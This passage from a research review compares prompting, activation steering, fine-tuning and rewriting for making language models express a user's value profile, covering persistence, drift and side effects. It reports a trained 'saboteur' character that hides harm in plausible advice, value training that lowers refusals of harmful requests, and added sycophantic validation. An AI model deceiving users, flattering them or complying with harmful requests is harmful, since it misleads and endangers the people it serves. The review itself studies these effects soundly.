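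The full profile also lists low priorities, so naming them can't be the whole explanation either. It lists all of them, including those irrelevant to the question, and leaves the model to infer which ones conflict. The advantage seems to come from stating the relevant conflict and which side the user is on. Even without that statement, selecting values has one benefit, a higher logic score (3.875 for the shorter prompt, compared with 3.637 for the full profile).

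The test may also slightly favour selection, because the same kind of relevance scoring determines both which values the targeted prompt names and which values count in the correlation. Any mistakes in that scoring therefore won't lower the targeted prompt's score.

### Results on Qwen and Gemini

Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the test on Qwen3 8B. They also repeated the prompt-only conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each cell gives the correlation, then the logic score.

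| Condition | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.096 / 4.074 | 0.064 / 4.032 |
| Demographics | 0.083 / 4.01 | 0.067 / 4.044 |
| Full-profile prompt | 0.399 / 2.903 | 0.214 / 3.725 |
| Steering | 0.343 / 3.239 | |
| Top-k prompt | 0.541 / 3.488 | 0.354 / 3.667 |
| LoRA | 0.249 / 3.982 | |
| Steering + top-k prompt | 0.543 / 2.744 | |
| LoRA + top-k prompt | 0.593 / 3.301 | |

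Two results hold on all three models. Demographics are useless, and the top-k prompt beats the full profile.

The comparison between methods holds less well on Qwen. On Llama, LoRA alone matched the top-k prompt, but on Qwen it reached less than half the prompt's correlation. LoRA hardly lowered Qwen's logic score, which suggests that the adapters didn't change its answers much. Adding steering to the prompt raised the correlation by only 0.002 and lowered the logic score by 0.744. Adding LoRA to the prompt still helped, but by 0.052, compared with 0.150 on Llama.

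Poole and Jahanbakhsh think Qwen may respond better to explicit instructions, which would leave less for the other methods to add. They also tuned steering less on Qwen, so steering's poor result there may partly reflect poorly chosen strength or layers. Anyone choosing a method would do well to test the prompt on their own model first, because training 19 adapters may not be worth the effort if the prompt works as well as it did on Qwen.

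The top-k prompt did worse on Gemini, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe as larger, than on either 8B model. Three models, only two of them open, are too few to establish a trend, so it is unclear whether prompting will improve enough with newer and larger models to make the other methods unnecessary.

### Which users get the worst match

The averages hide large differences between users. The table groups users by their top value and gives each model's correlation without personalisation, then with the best method tested on it (LoRA plus the top-k prompt for Llama and Qwen, the top-k prompt alone for Gemini).

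| User's top value | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance over people | −0.04 / 0.41 | −0.04 / 0.52 | −0.08 / 0.26 |
| Control of resources | −0.04 / 0.48 | −0.05 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.37 |
| Achievement | 0.11 / 0.43 | 0.08 / 0.47 | 0.13 / 0.32 |
| Personal security | 0.04 / 0.42 | 0.01 / 0.54 | 0.04 / 0.29 |
| Self-direction in action | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.51 | 0.04 / 0.31 |
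| Caring | 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.16 / 0.60 | 0.07 / 0.35 |
| Concern for all people | 0.23 / 0.54 | 0.17 / 0.68 | 0.15 / 0.42 |

People who most prize power or achievement tend to get the worst match. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that these values are harder to steer towards, and suspect the models' prosocial and cautious defaults are the cause. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on personality and emotion, offers a similar explanation for traits that are hard to steer: training has made the models agreeable and emotionally stable.

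The defaults seem to explain where users start. Without personalisation, the advice for someone who prizes dominance runs slightly against their priorities. On all three models, users who rank dominance first gain more from personalisation than those who rank caring first (0.45 against 0.37 on Llama), and so do users who prize control of resources. This closes part of the gap, and their final scores are low mainly because they started so far behind.

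Achievement users, by contrast, start near the average on every model but still end up close to the bottom, with a gain of only 0.19 on Gemini. Something other than the default must be limiting their gains, and the paper doesn't identify it.

The "cautious" part of the explanation also looks doubtful. People who put their own security first start near zero on all three models and finish among the worst served, although a cautious model should suit them. The defaults seem to favour other people's interests over the user's more than they favour caution over risk. The woman, who ranks independence first, would get a worse match than a similar user who ranks caring first.

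Conformity does not appear to be a problem here, although Kim and colleagues found it hard to change with prompts. On Llama, the correlation reached 0.57 for users who put conformity to rules first. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured how far a value's intensity moved, whereas a correlation can be high if the default answer already ranks the value about right.

### What human readers saw

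Two language models produced all the scores above, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran two studies to see whether people agreed with them.

In the first, 52 people gave 549 ratings of the logic of 299 answers, using the same instructions as the judge.

| Condition | Human rating | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Top-k prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| LoRA + top-k prompt | 3.88 | 3.41 |

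The judge and the human raters put the conditions in the same order, but people saw a much smaller loss. For LoRA with the prompt, the judge took off 0.56 points and people took off 0.22. One possible reason is that the judge marks answers down for the values they express, despite its instructions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh favour this reading because, under the top-k prompt alone, answers aimed at personal values such as achievement scored 3.68 on logic, while those aimed at social values scored 3.86. In their view, the prompt changes which values the answer emphasises but not how well the model reasons. But a model may also argue worse when it argues against its usual leanings, and these scores can't distinguish that from bias in the judge.

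The human ratings are also imperfect, because people hardly agreed with each other about individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.10 between two people and 0.21 between a person and the judge. If many participants gave most answers about a 4 without reading closely, real differences between the conditions would look smaller than they are. The true loss of logic for LoRA with the prompt could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates. People did not rate steering, so its low logic scores come only from the judge, although the printed examples suggest that the scores are at least partly justified.

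The second study matters more for value control. Fifty-one people read answers from the base model and from the top-k prompt, and rated on a scale from 1 to 6 how strongly the answers emphasized particular values. They did not know which values the prompt had targeted.

| Values rated | Base model | Top-k prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
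| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded averages. Readers saw no side effects. The change in the targets was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but tiny, equivalent to one rating in five rising by one point.

A rank correlation can nearly triple, as it does here from 0.131 to 0.372, even when the ratings barely change, because it depends only on their order. Suppose readers would give the woman's original answer 4.5 for personal security and 4.4 for self-direction. Raising self-direction by 0.19 reverses the order. If these were the only two relevant values, the correlation with her profile would go from −1 to +1, though she might not notice any difference in emphasis.

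The headline figures are therefore best read as evidence that, with the top-k prompt, an automatic rater more often puts a user's relevant values in the right order. They don't show that the answers express those values much more strongly, and readers saw only a slight change on average. If the prompt had often reversed the recommendation, as it did for the residency, readers would probably have seen a larger shift in the target values.

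The automatic rater may also rate the shift as larger than people do. Its ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.48), but Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't give the average shift it measured on the same answers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from ranking and how much from the rater overstating the change.

They tested the top-k prompt on readers because it has the weakest effect of their targeted methods and doesn't change the writing style. LoRA with the prompt may well produce a change that readers can see. But no human checked the values in any LoRA or steered answer, including those used to calculate the 0.522. The adapters also learned from GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. A model may detect a value more easily in phrasing typical of its own family, which would favour LoRA over the other methods.

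### Tests on personality traits and other targets

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared methods on 50 behaviours, from double spacing to sounding like Albert Einstein. They describe the study as including fine-tuning, but report results only for prompting and steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at a single layer, using the difference between average activations. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The prompting scores below are also for Llama.

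| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. Steering can make a model more outgoing, but it can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. Values are more like personality traits than public figures, so on this explanation steering should work nearly as well as prompting on values, as it did on Llama in the Michigan study.

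The two studies also agree that steering lowers the quality of answers more than prompting does. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. These averages probably understate how good steered answers can be. Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20, and the behaviour was usually clearest at low to moderate strengths, so the averages seem to include many answers that too much steering had ruined.

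They also found that the best strength varied with the type of behaviour, and that the separation between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). Poole and Jahanbakhsh used one strength for all 19 values, so the steering may have been too strong for some values and too weak for others, which would lower the method's average.

A larger comparison by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, includes fine-tuning among the 23 methods it tested on two small Gemma 2 models. The targets were 500 concepts found as features inside the models, with no connection to values. The table shows some of the results for the 2-billion-weight model on English questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model.

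| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept inserted | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| Steering, trained at all layers (A-PSR) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |

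LoRA again has a somewhat stronger effect than a good prompt and does more damage. No form of steering on either Gemma model produced more of the concept than the best prompt without causing more side effects, averaged over 11 measures.

The two versions of steering differ a lot, though. Poole and Jahanbakhsh computed their directions from activations, without training them on the model's output, and Yang and colleagues found that methods of this kind generally gave the worst balance between effect and side effects. A-PSR trains its direction and varies the strength from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced A-PSR, reports that the all-layer version beat prompting at expressing personality traits on most of the models tested. That agrees with the gain in the table but conflicts with the overall verdict of Yang and colleagues, which took many more side effects into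 account. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's result may therefore understate what steering can do for values, but probably not by enough to make steering the method that reduces quality least.

In the table, a prompt written specially for the concept had a stronger effect than a fixed template and reduced relevance by about a third as much. The top-k prompt is a fixed template filled in with the values and their definitions, so it could probably be improved too.

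*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a reason to expect steering to work less well for detailed profiles. Steering could match or beat prompting on broad targets, but it fell further behind as the targets became more specific. Making an answer favour independence in action, put caring slightly lower and mention security briefly is a much narrower target than just making it favour independence.

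### The missing comparison with rewriting

Neither Poole and Jahanbakhsh nor Bas and Novak tested a rewriter. *VISA* compares its rewriter with prompted rewriters and with rewriters trained in other ways, but not with activation steering. No known study compares all four methods on the same task.

Researchers could add rewriting to the Michigan test as a fourth method without much work. A rewriter would receive the base model's answer and the two target values, and the same raters would score the result. Every original answer picks a side, so the test would be hard for a rewriter that had to keep the core advice. Running the test with and without permission to change the recommendation would show how much of the match with a user's profile depends on the recommendation itself.

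## Whether the values hold in new contexts, under pressure and after further training

Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored short answers to separate questions. Someone who relies on a value profile for months will change the subject, talk at length and paste in other people's text, and the vendor may retrain the model. These changes are more likely to disrupt some methods than others.

| What changes | Methods most exposed | Reason |
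|---|---|---|
| Topic or wording | Fine-tuning, steering | Both derive a value from a limited set of texts, which may not resemble the new question |
| Length of the conversation | Prompting | The instruction stays the same length while the text after it grows |
| A contrary instruction | Prompting | One sentence in the input can contradict another |
| The model's weights | Fine-tuning, steering | New training can overwrite trained values, and it changes the activations that the value directions came from |

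These reasons follow from how the methods work, and researchers have tested only some of them. Rewriting seems the least vulnerable, because the rewriter handles each finished answer separately and doesn't change when the model that wrote the answer is retrained. But *VISA*'s rewriter also reads the user's question, so a contrary instruction in the question could still affect it.

### New topics and wordings

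In *Stick to your role!* (2024), Kovač and colleagues studied how stable the values that models express are. A later result from Kim and colleagues complicates the idea of a stable profile. Their value prompts shifted answers to related and unrelated questions about equally, but the unprompted answers already leaned one way on related questions and clustered near neutral on unrelated ones.

A prompt that shifts scores equally on every topic can therefore still leave the model expressing a value more strongly on some topics than on others. If answers about careers start at +3 for self-direction and answers about pension forms start at 0, a prompt that adds 3 points brings them to +6 and +3. A rewriter given a fixed target could in principle correct this, because it would adjust each answer to that target instead of adding the same amount to all of them.

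Changing the language is an extreme form of rewording. Kim and colleagues built reference databases in Arabic, Chinese and Korean and tested three open models on benevolence, power and achievement. In all three languages, requests to support a value produced clearly different scores from requests to reject it. The team skipped the human corrections it had used for English, so the result is better evidence that the requests shift scores in the intended direction than of how large the shift is.

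The clearest warning about fine-tuning still comes from Nie and colleagues, whose adapters learned conformity from sentences about manners and then failed on posts about family boundaries. Steering carries the same risk, but matched pairs of texts, like those in ConVA, reduce it.

### Long conversations

Kim and colleagues also ran conversations of 100 turns. Only in the first turn did they tell Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence. The models then answered 100 questions from a values questionnaire in random order, and the ranking evaluator scored each answer separately. The team repeated this 50 times for each condition.

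The prompt's effect faded over the conversation, with scores drifting towards neutral in both conditions. Rejection of the value faded slightly faster than support for it. The test covered only one value and two models, and a conversation of a hundred unrelated questions is unusual. The woman deciding whether to resign would probably stay on one subject and mention her priorities again, which might slow the fading.

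Other research on assigned characters finds the same tendency. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the proposed causes. The main one involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. As the conversation grows, attention is spread over more text, and the system prompt has less influence. Sycophancy may also contribute.

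If that explanation is right, repeating the value instruction every few turns should help. The effects of steering and fine-tuning shouldn't fade for this reason, because the program adds the steering direction at every token and the trained weights stay the same. However, the earlier conversation could still move a steered or fine-tuned model's answers away from the profile.

Drift depends on a conversation's subject as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far three open models moved from their default assistant character by projecting their activations onto a direction associated with that character. Drift was most common in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while conversations about coding generally stayed stable. The study did not measure drift from an assigned profile, but a conversation about leaving a job and worrying about one's family is more like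 therapy than coding. Value control may therefore be least stable in personal conversations of this kind, where people most want it.

Tests that interview a model about its character may also be too easy. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) distinguishes interview-style dialogues from dialogues in which the user wants a task done, and describes the second kind as harder because the model must follow instructions while staying in character. Kim and colleagues' questionnaire is closer to an interview.

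Software can also lose the instruction altogether. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents whose assigned character is still visible in the conversation but no longer has system-level priority. Such an agent may sound as if it has recovered its character, so the paper tests separately whether it also acts in character.

### An instruction to drop the character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared how well prompted, steered and trained characters persist after the model is told to stop role-playing. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B each of 11 characters. Most are defined by a style, such as being sarcastic, poetic or over-apologetic. Three are closer to values: one puts the flourishing of humanity first, one is loving, and one is a saboteur that hides harm in plausible advice.

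Each character starts as a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to find some humor even in serious subjects. Training then has two stages.

1. In distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the in-character answers. The training data leaves out the system prompt, so the small model learns to write this way without being told to.
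2. In introspection, the distilled model writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 reflections on itself, including letters, diary entries and encyclopedia-style biographies, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution doesn't mention.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters in both stages and then merged them. They compared the result with distillation alone, a system prompt containing the constitution, and activation steering across the middle three quarters of the layers. They had to set the steering strength by hand for each model (0.7, 4.0 and 525), which they consider a drawback of steering.

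Every model answered 500 new questions, first unaltered and then with one of eight instructions added at the end. One instruction was to ignore any notion of role-play and respond in a way that is true to the model's real identity. The researchers trained a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model, on answers from all four methods without the added instructions. They then used it to predict which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Its F1 score on the answers given with the added instructions measured how well the models had kept their characters.

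Characters set by a system prompt broke most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models had the highest scores on average, and adding introspection to distillation worked better than distillation alone.

In a second test, the original model, without any character, answered a question. The user then asked it to say more, and a trained model wrote the follow-up with no contrary instruction. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the character in that follow-up.

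| F1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A single ordinary answer in the conversation was enough to pull some distilled models back towards their old manner. The text of a long conversation can therefore affect how a model behaves even after training. Introspection removed most of the effect, though we don't know whether it would still do so after 50 such answers.

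Maiya and colleagues also used GLM 4.5 Air to judge which of two answers was more coherent, given the character. The fully trained models beat the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons on Llama, 93% on Qwen and 57% on Gemma, and beat the steered ones in 78%, 94% and 82%, respectively. GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the preferred answers in the training data, so its judgments may have been biased towards text that resembled its own.

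They report that training hardly affected general capability except in the saboteur, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. Their figures don't quite support this. The table gives results for two of the five benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| | TruthfulQA: before / flourishing / loving / saboteur | MMLU: before / flourishing / loving / saboteur |
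|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 / 42.9 / 45.4 / 34.1 | 67.4 / 64.1 / 65.3 / 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 / 47.9 / 47.4 / 35.6 | 74.1 / 74.2 / 74.4 / 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 / 44.5 / 46.6 / 35.8 | 60.6 / 59.5 / 59.2 / 56.8 |

The two benign characters lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA by about seven points, with standard errors of only 1.2. They raised its score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by more than ten points. Training clearly changed Qwen, even if the changes roughly balance out.

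### From characters to graded profiles

The ranking of methods probably carries over to value profiles, because other text can override a system prompt whether the prompt describes a persona or a set of priorities. The size of the differences between methods is much less certain.

The classifier only has to tell 11 very different characters apart, and a trace of sarcasm may be enough for that, so a character could lose half its strength and still get a high F1. That loss would be a serious failure for the woman's profile, because an answer that supports self-direction at half the requested strength may recommend staying. Testing graded profiles would require measuring the intensity of each value before and after the contrary instruction.

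Training a character also changes many traits together. Maiya and colleagues let each model choose between two randomly paired traits, out of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often it chose them. The rankings of the three models correlated at 0.44 on average before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This training strengthened the traits described in the constitution and also suppressed their opposites, which were not in the text. That is useful for building one consistent character on several models, but it gives little evidence of whether training could keep self-direction slightly above caring.

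### Training for another purpose

A vendor might fine-tune a model on medical texts and, without intending to, change how it weighs independence against family duty. *VISA* tested for this kind of value drift by fine-tuning three models of different sizes on mathematics, medicine or law. It measured four cultural dimensions:

- traditional or secular-rational values
- survival or self-expression
- collectivism or individualism
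- traditional or progressive gender roles

The test has 60 questions, and by default the model answers each one 20 times. GPT-4o compares every answer with a fixed reference answer and picks, for example, the more individualistic of the two. The model's score on a dimension is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picks its answer. If that share is 60% before training and 70% afterwards, the model has become more individualistic by this measure. The fine-tuned models shifted on these scales even though the training texts were not about values.

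The least worrying explanation is that any fine-tuning changes how a model writes, and GPT-4o classifies some of those changes in style as changes in values. Worked algebra solutions take no obvious position on gender roles, but training on them could still change a model's tone. A model that becomes terser, for example, may leave out a sentence about respecting one's parents. Whether the cause is style or values may not matter to the user, since the sentence is missing in both cases.

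*Value Drifts* (2025) found that the same base model expressed different values depending on whether it was trained on WildChat or Alpaca, two datasets used mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Preference optimisation afterwards changed those values very little. A developer who chooses a dataset for general helpfulness is therefore also choosing which values the model will express.

### Searching for training text that causes less drift

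*VISA* offers a remedy that uses its rewriter in an unexpected place. The rewriter edits the training examples before fine-tuning, and the resulting model answers on its own. Nobody knows in advance which values the edited examples should express, so the system searches for them:

1. It draws several candidate value profiles at random from a bell-shaped distribution around a current best guess.
2. For each candidate, the rewriter produces a version of the training data that expresses that profile.
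3. A brief trial update on each version gives a temporary model, which receives a reward of $R = \text{accuracy} + (1 - \text{drift})$.
4. The system moves the distribution towards the candidates with above-average rewards and repeats the process.

The formulas printed for the last step can't be quite right. They add the average of the good profiles to the current guess, where one would expect them to add the difference between that average and the guess. They also can only widen the distribution, although the text describes it as narrowing. The working code presumably differs from the printed formulas.

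The experiment trained two Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and tested them on the mathematics questions in MMLU.

| | Drift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, before training | 0 | 36.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.119 | 38.1% |
| With the search | 0.078 | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0 | 52.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.077 | 57.7% |
| With the search | 0.044 | 57.6% |

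On the larger model, the search removed 43% of the drift with almost no loss of accuracy. If the drift figure is an average change in win rate, it fell from about eight percentage points to about four.

One reason to be careful with this result is that the search selects profiles by the same two measures that appear in the table, so it was partly optimised for the test. It could also choose from many trial runs, while ordinary fine-tuning could not. The untrained models score zero by definition, so their scores don't show how much results would vary if someone tested an unchanged model twice. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with chance variation by repeating all five of its training paths with two more random seeds and reporting the spread.

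The rewriter may also help for a reason unrelated to values. If it is the Qwen3 4B model from *VISA*'s main test, the edited solutions will sound more like a Qwen model's own writing, and training another Qwen model on familiar wording should disturb it less. Rewriting the solutions without a value target would have been a good control.

The experiment protects a model's default values. No study here took a model trained to match a user's profile, trained it further on mathematics and checked whether it still matched the profile. A developer could detach a value adapter, train the model and reattach the adapter, but the adapter would then modify weights it wasn't trained with.

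### Predicting drift from the data

Predicting which values a dataset will change would take less compute than training a model to find out. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a project from the MATS research programme, tried to do this. It used the same 43,960 questions as Tim's note on value rankings, grouped into 265 values, and studied Olmo 3 7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are all public.

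Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had little effect. Differences in the training data may explain why DPO had a large effect here but not in *Value Drifts*. DPO changes values little when the two answers in each preference pair express similar values, but it could change them a good deal when the pairs consistently reward compliance.

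To predict the changes, the researchers computed a difference $\delta_d$ for each training example $d$. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the activations for the example answer minus those for the answer the model would have written itself. For DPO, it is the preferred answer minus the rejected one. They projected these onto each value direction $v$ and averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$\hat{c}_v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \delta_d \cdot v$$

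A value with a high $\hat{c}_v$ should rise more than the others. The predicted and actual rankings of changes correlated positively for most models, and using only 1% of the data gave similar predictions. For supervised fine-tuning, comparing the texts without the model's activations predicted the changes better. But this text comparison failed on a dataset of buggy code. Training on that dataset lowered some safety-related values although the prompts looked harmless, and the method that used activations detected this.

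The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive, and much of the method's success may come from predicting refusals. For many of the values, the answer that most favours the value is a refusal, so a method can get many values right just by predicting whether a model will refuse more often. The method predicts the order of the changes but not their size.

DPO on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made Olmo less safe. Each preferred answer was safer than the rejected one, so the formula predicted a safer model, but even the preferred answers were less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. Training for security on pairs of two reckless answers could similarly make a model more reckless.

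### Whether persistence is a merit

All these tests count unchanged values as a success. That is the right standard for the woman if she pastes in a letter from her employer that urges loyalty, or if the conversation has run for two hours. A profile that fades is in one respect worse than none, because she will still think the advice fits her priorities after the model has returned to its defaults.

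The test in *Open Character Training* can reward a model for ignoring a reasonable request. Some of its eight instructions are plainly attempts to break the character, but one politely asks for a neutral, natural tone, which any user might want. A model that stays sarcastic after that request still scores well. The scores are also averages over all 11 characters, including the saboteur, so the training that protects a loving character may make a harmful one just as hard to override with instructions.

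People's priorities also change. If the woman's partner falls ill and security becomes more important to her than independence, she can edit a prompt in a minute. With a trained profile, she would need a different adapter, and if the vendor trained the values into a closed model, she may be unable to change them.

I would not expect one level of persistence to suit both situations, since what matters is who is asking for the change.

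A user's own request should override the profile, but a sentence in a letter she pastes from her employer should not. Maiya and colleagues put every contrary instruction at the end of the user's message, so their test can't distinguish these two cases. A better test would put the same sentence sometimes in the user's own request and sometimes in a pasted document, and count it as a failure if the model treated both alike.

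## What value control costs in facts, reasoning and other behaviour

Even when value control succeeds, it may reduce a model's knowledge, weaken its arguments or change its behaviour in ways nobody requested. The term "alignment tax" usually refers only to the loss of knowledge or skill. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that this loss is most severe in small models. Nearly all experiments on value control use small models, so they may overstate the loss in large ones.

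Value control can have three kinds of side effects, and a method can cause one without the others. Suppose the woman deciding whether to resign asks a value-controlled model for advice. If the model can no longer explain how notice periods work, it has lost knowledge, which a benchmark might detect. If it can still explain them but leaves them out in favour of praising independence, only this answer is worse, and the model's benchmark scores could stay the same. If the advice is correct and well argued but the model now also agrees with whatever she says, its behaviour has changed in a way she didn't ask for.

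| Method | Lost knowledge or skill | Worse answer | Unrequested behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Only while the prompt is present | Weaker argument, irrelevant reasons | Refusals, changed answers to unrelated questions |
| Activation steering | Only while steering is on | Missing facts, broken sentences | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Fine-tuning | Until someone removes the adapter or retrains the model | Weaker argument | More or fewer refusals, more flattery |
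| Rewriting | None in the first model | Dropped or invented facts | New reasons for an unchanged recommendation |

### Training 15 values into eight models

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, give the broadest account of unrequested changes. They define values as behavioural traits that a reader can find in a model's text, and chose 15: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalization, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humor, justice, discretion, deception and violence. They included deception and violence to test the effect on safety. They don't use Schwartz's values, which they consider hard to express in a conversation.

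The training data came from four preference datasets (HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), which developers commonly use to make models helpful and harmless. Arora and colleagues used a Mistral model to list the values expressed in each answer. For each value, they kept the pairs of answers in which only one expressed it and marked that one as preferred, even if the original annotators had rejected it. This gave 66,509 pairs for empathy but only 637 for violence.

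On average, human readers found the target value in 77% of a sample of these answers. The figure was 99% for violence but 38% for empathy, perhaps because readers expect empathy from a chatbot and mark it only when it stands out.

Arora and colleagues then used DPO to train a LoRA adapter for each value on eight versions of three open models with 8 to 13 billion weights. Some versions were raw text predictors and others were finished assistants. The models answered 6,360 prompts about political issues. The table shows the percentage of answers that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

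| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B, raw | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, raw | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B, assistant | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, assistant | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

In the assistants, the prompt caused nearly all of the change in expressed values, and training alone caused very little. This affects how to interpret the side effects below, because a method that barely changes the requested value has little chance to damage anything else.

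### Other values, refusals and validation

Models trained and prompted to express one value sometimes expressed others too. Creativity was often accompanied by innovation, honesty by transparency and respect, and justice by fairness. This overlap is unsurprising because the values are close in meaning. The assistants asked for deception mostly expressed transparency and accountability instead, which Arora and colleagues attribute to earlier safety training. The deception dataset was also small, at 1,780 pairs.

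In the post-trained models, empathy was among the five most frequent values for eight of the other 14 targets. But these models express a lot of empathy even without the intervention, and the ranking measures how often each value appeared afterwards, not how much it rose.

Training roughly preserved or increased the number of different values that a model expressed across its answers, but prompting reduced it, which a score for the target value would not show. A model prompted for independence might therefore leave out considerations that the woman would have liked to hear about, even if none of its answers argues against them.

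To test safety, Arora and colleagues gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, with both the prompt and the training in place. Refusals rose for values such as empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and fell for deception and violence. They fell most for creativity, which sounds harmless. Kim and colleagues' wording for self-direction includes independence in "creating", so a profile like the woman's could conceivably weaken refusals too, but that would need its own test. AdvBench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that had become unhelpfully cautious would look safer on it.

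The other behavioural test was AnthroBench, which measures 14 kinds of human-like language. Models trained for any of the 15 values showed more empathy and more validation, meaning that they treated the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate. Training for open-mindedness had some of the largest effects in the Mistral assistant, and training for humor led it to claim that it had a physical body. Expressions of desire decreased, but the unchanged models had scored high on that measure.

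Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic, but their test supports only the weaker claim that the models are more validating. Telling the woman that her worry about money is understandable is validation, and it may be accurate. Sycophancy would be agreeing that her pension is safe when it isn't, and detecting that requires questions in which the user is wrong. Arora and colleagues did not measure dependence, but they cite a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that links sycophantic AI to greater dependence and weaker prosocial intentions.

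It is also unclear whether the values caused the change. Training for deception and violence also increased validation, though they have little in common with empathy. All 15 conditions used DPO on chatbot conversations and a system prompt naming a value. A control adapter trained on random pairs from the same datasets would have shown how much validation comes from the training data alone.

### Benchmarks after fine-tuning

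Arora and colleagues conclude that their method does not reduce general ability. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.01 on average, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by between −0.03 and +0.05. These appear to be fractions of the questions, which would mean that MMLU was stable but the change on GSM8K ranged from a loss of three percentage points to a gain of five. TruthfulQA, apparently scored out of 100, fell by 5.6 in the raw Llama model and rose by 4.2 in the Llama assistant. Each figure is an average over 15 values, so it could hide a larger loss for one of them.

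The benchmarks showed no loss for the assistants, but this is only limited reassurance. If they ran without the value prompt, as the default settings suggest, they tested models that expressed the target value in only about 4% of their answers. Weakening the DPO penalty that keeps a model close to the original had a much stronger effect on expression. With both prompt and training, fairness rose from 47% of answers to 82%, and creativity from 22% to 51%. The reported benchmark scores come from the milder setting, with the stronger penalty.

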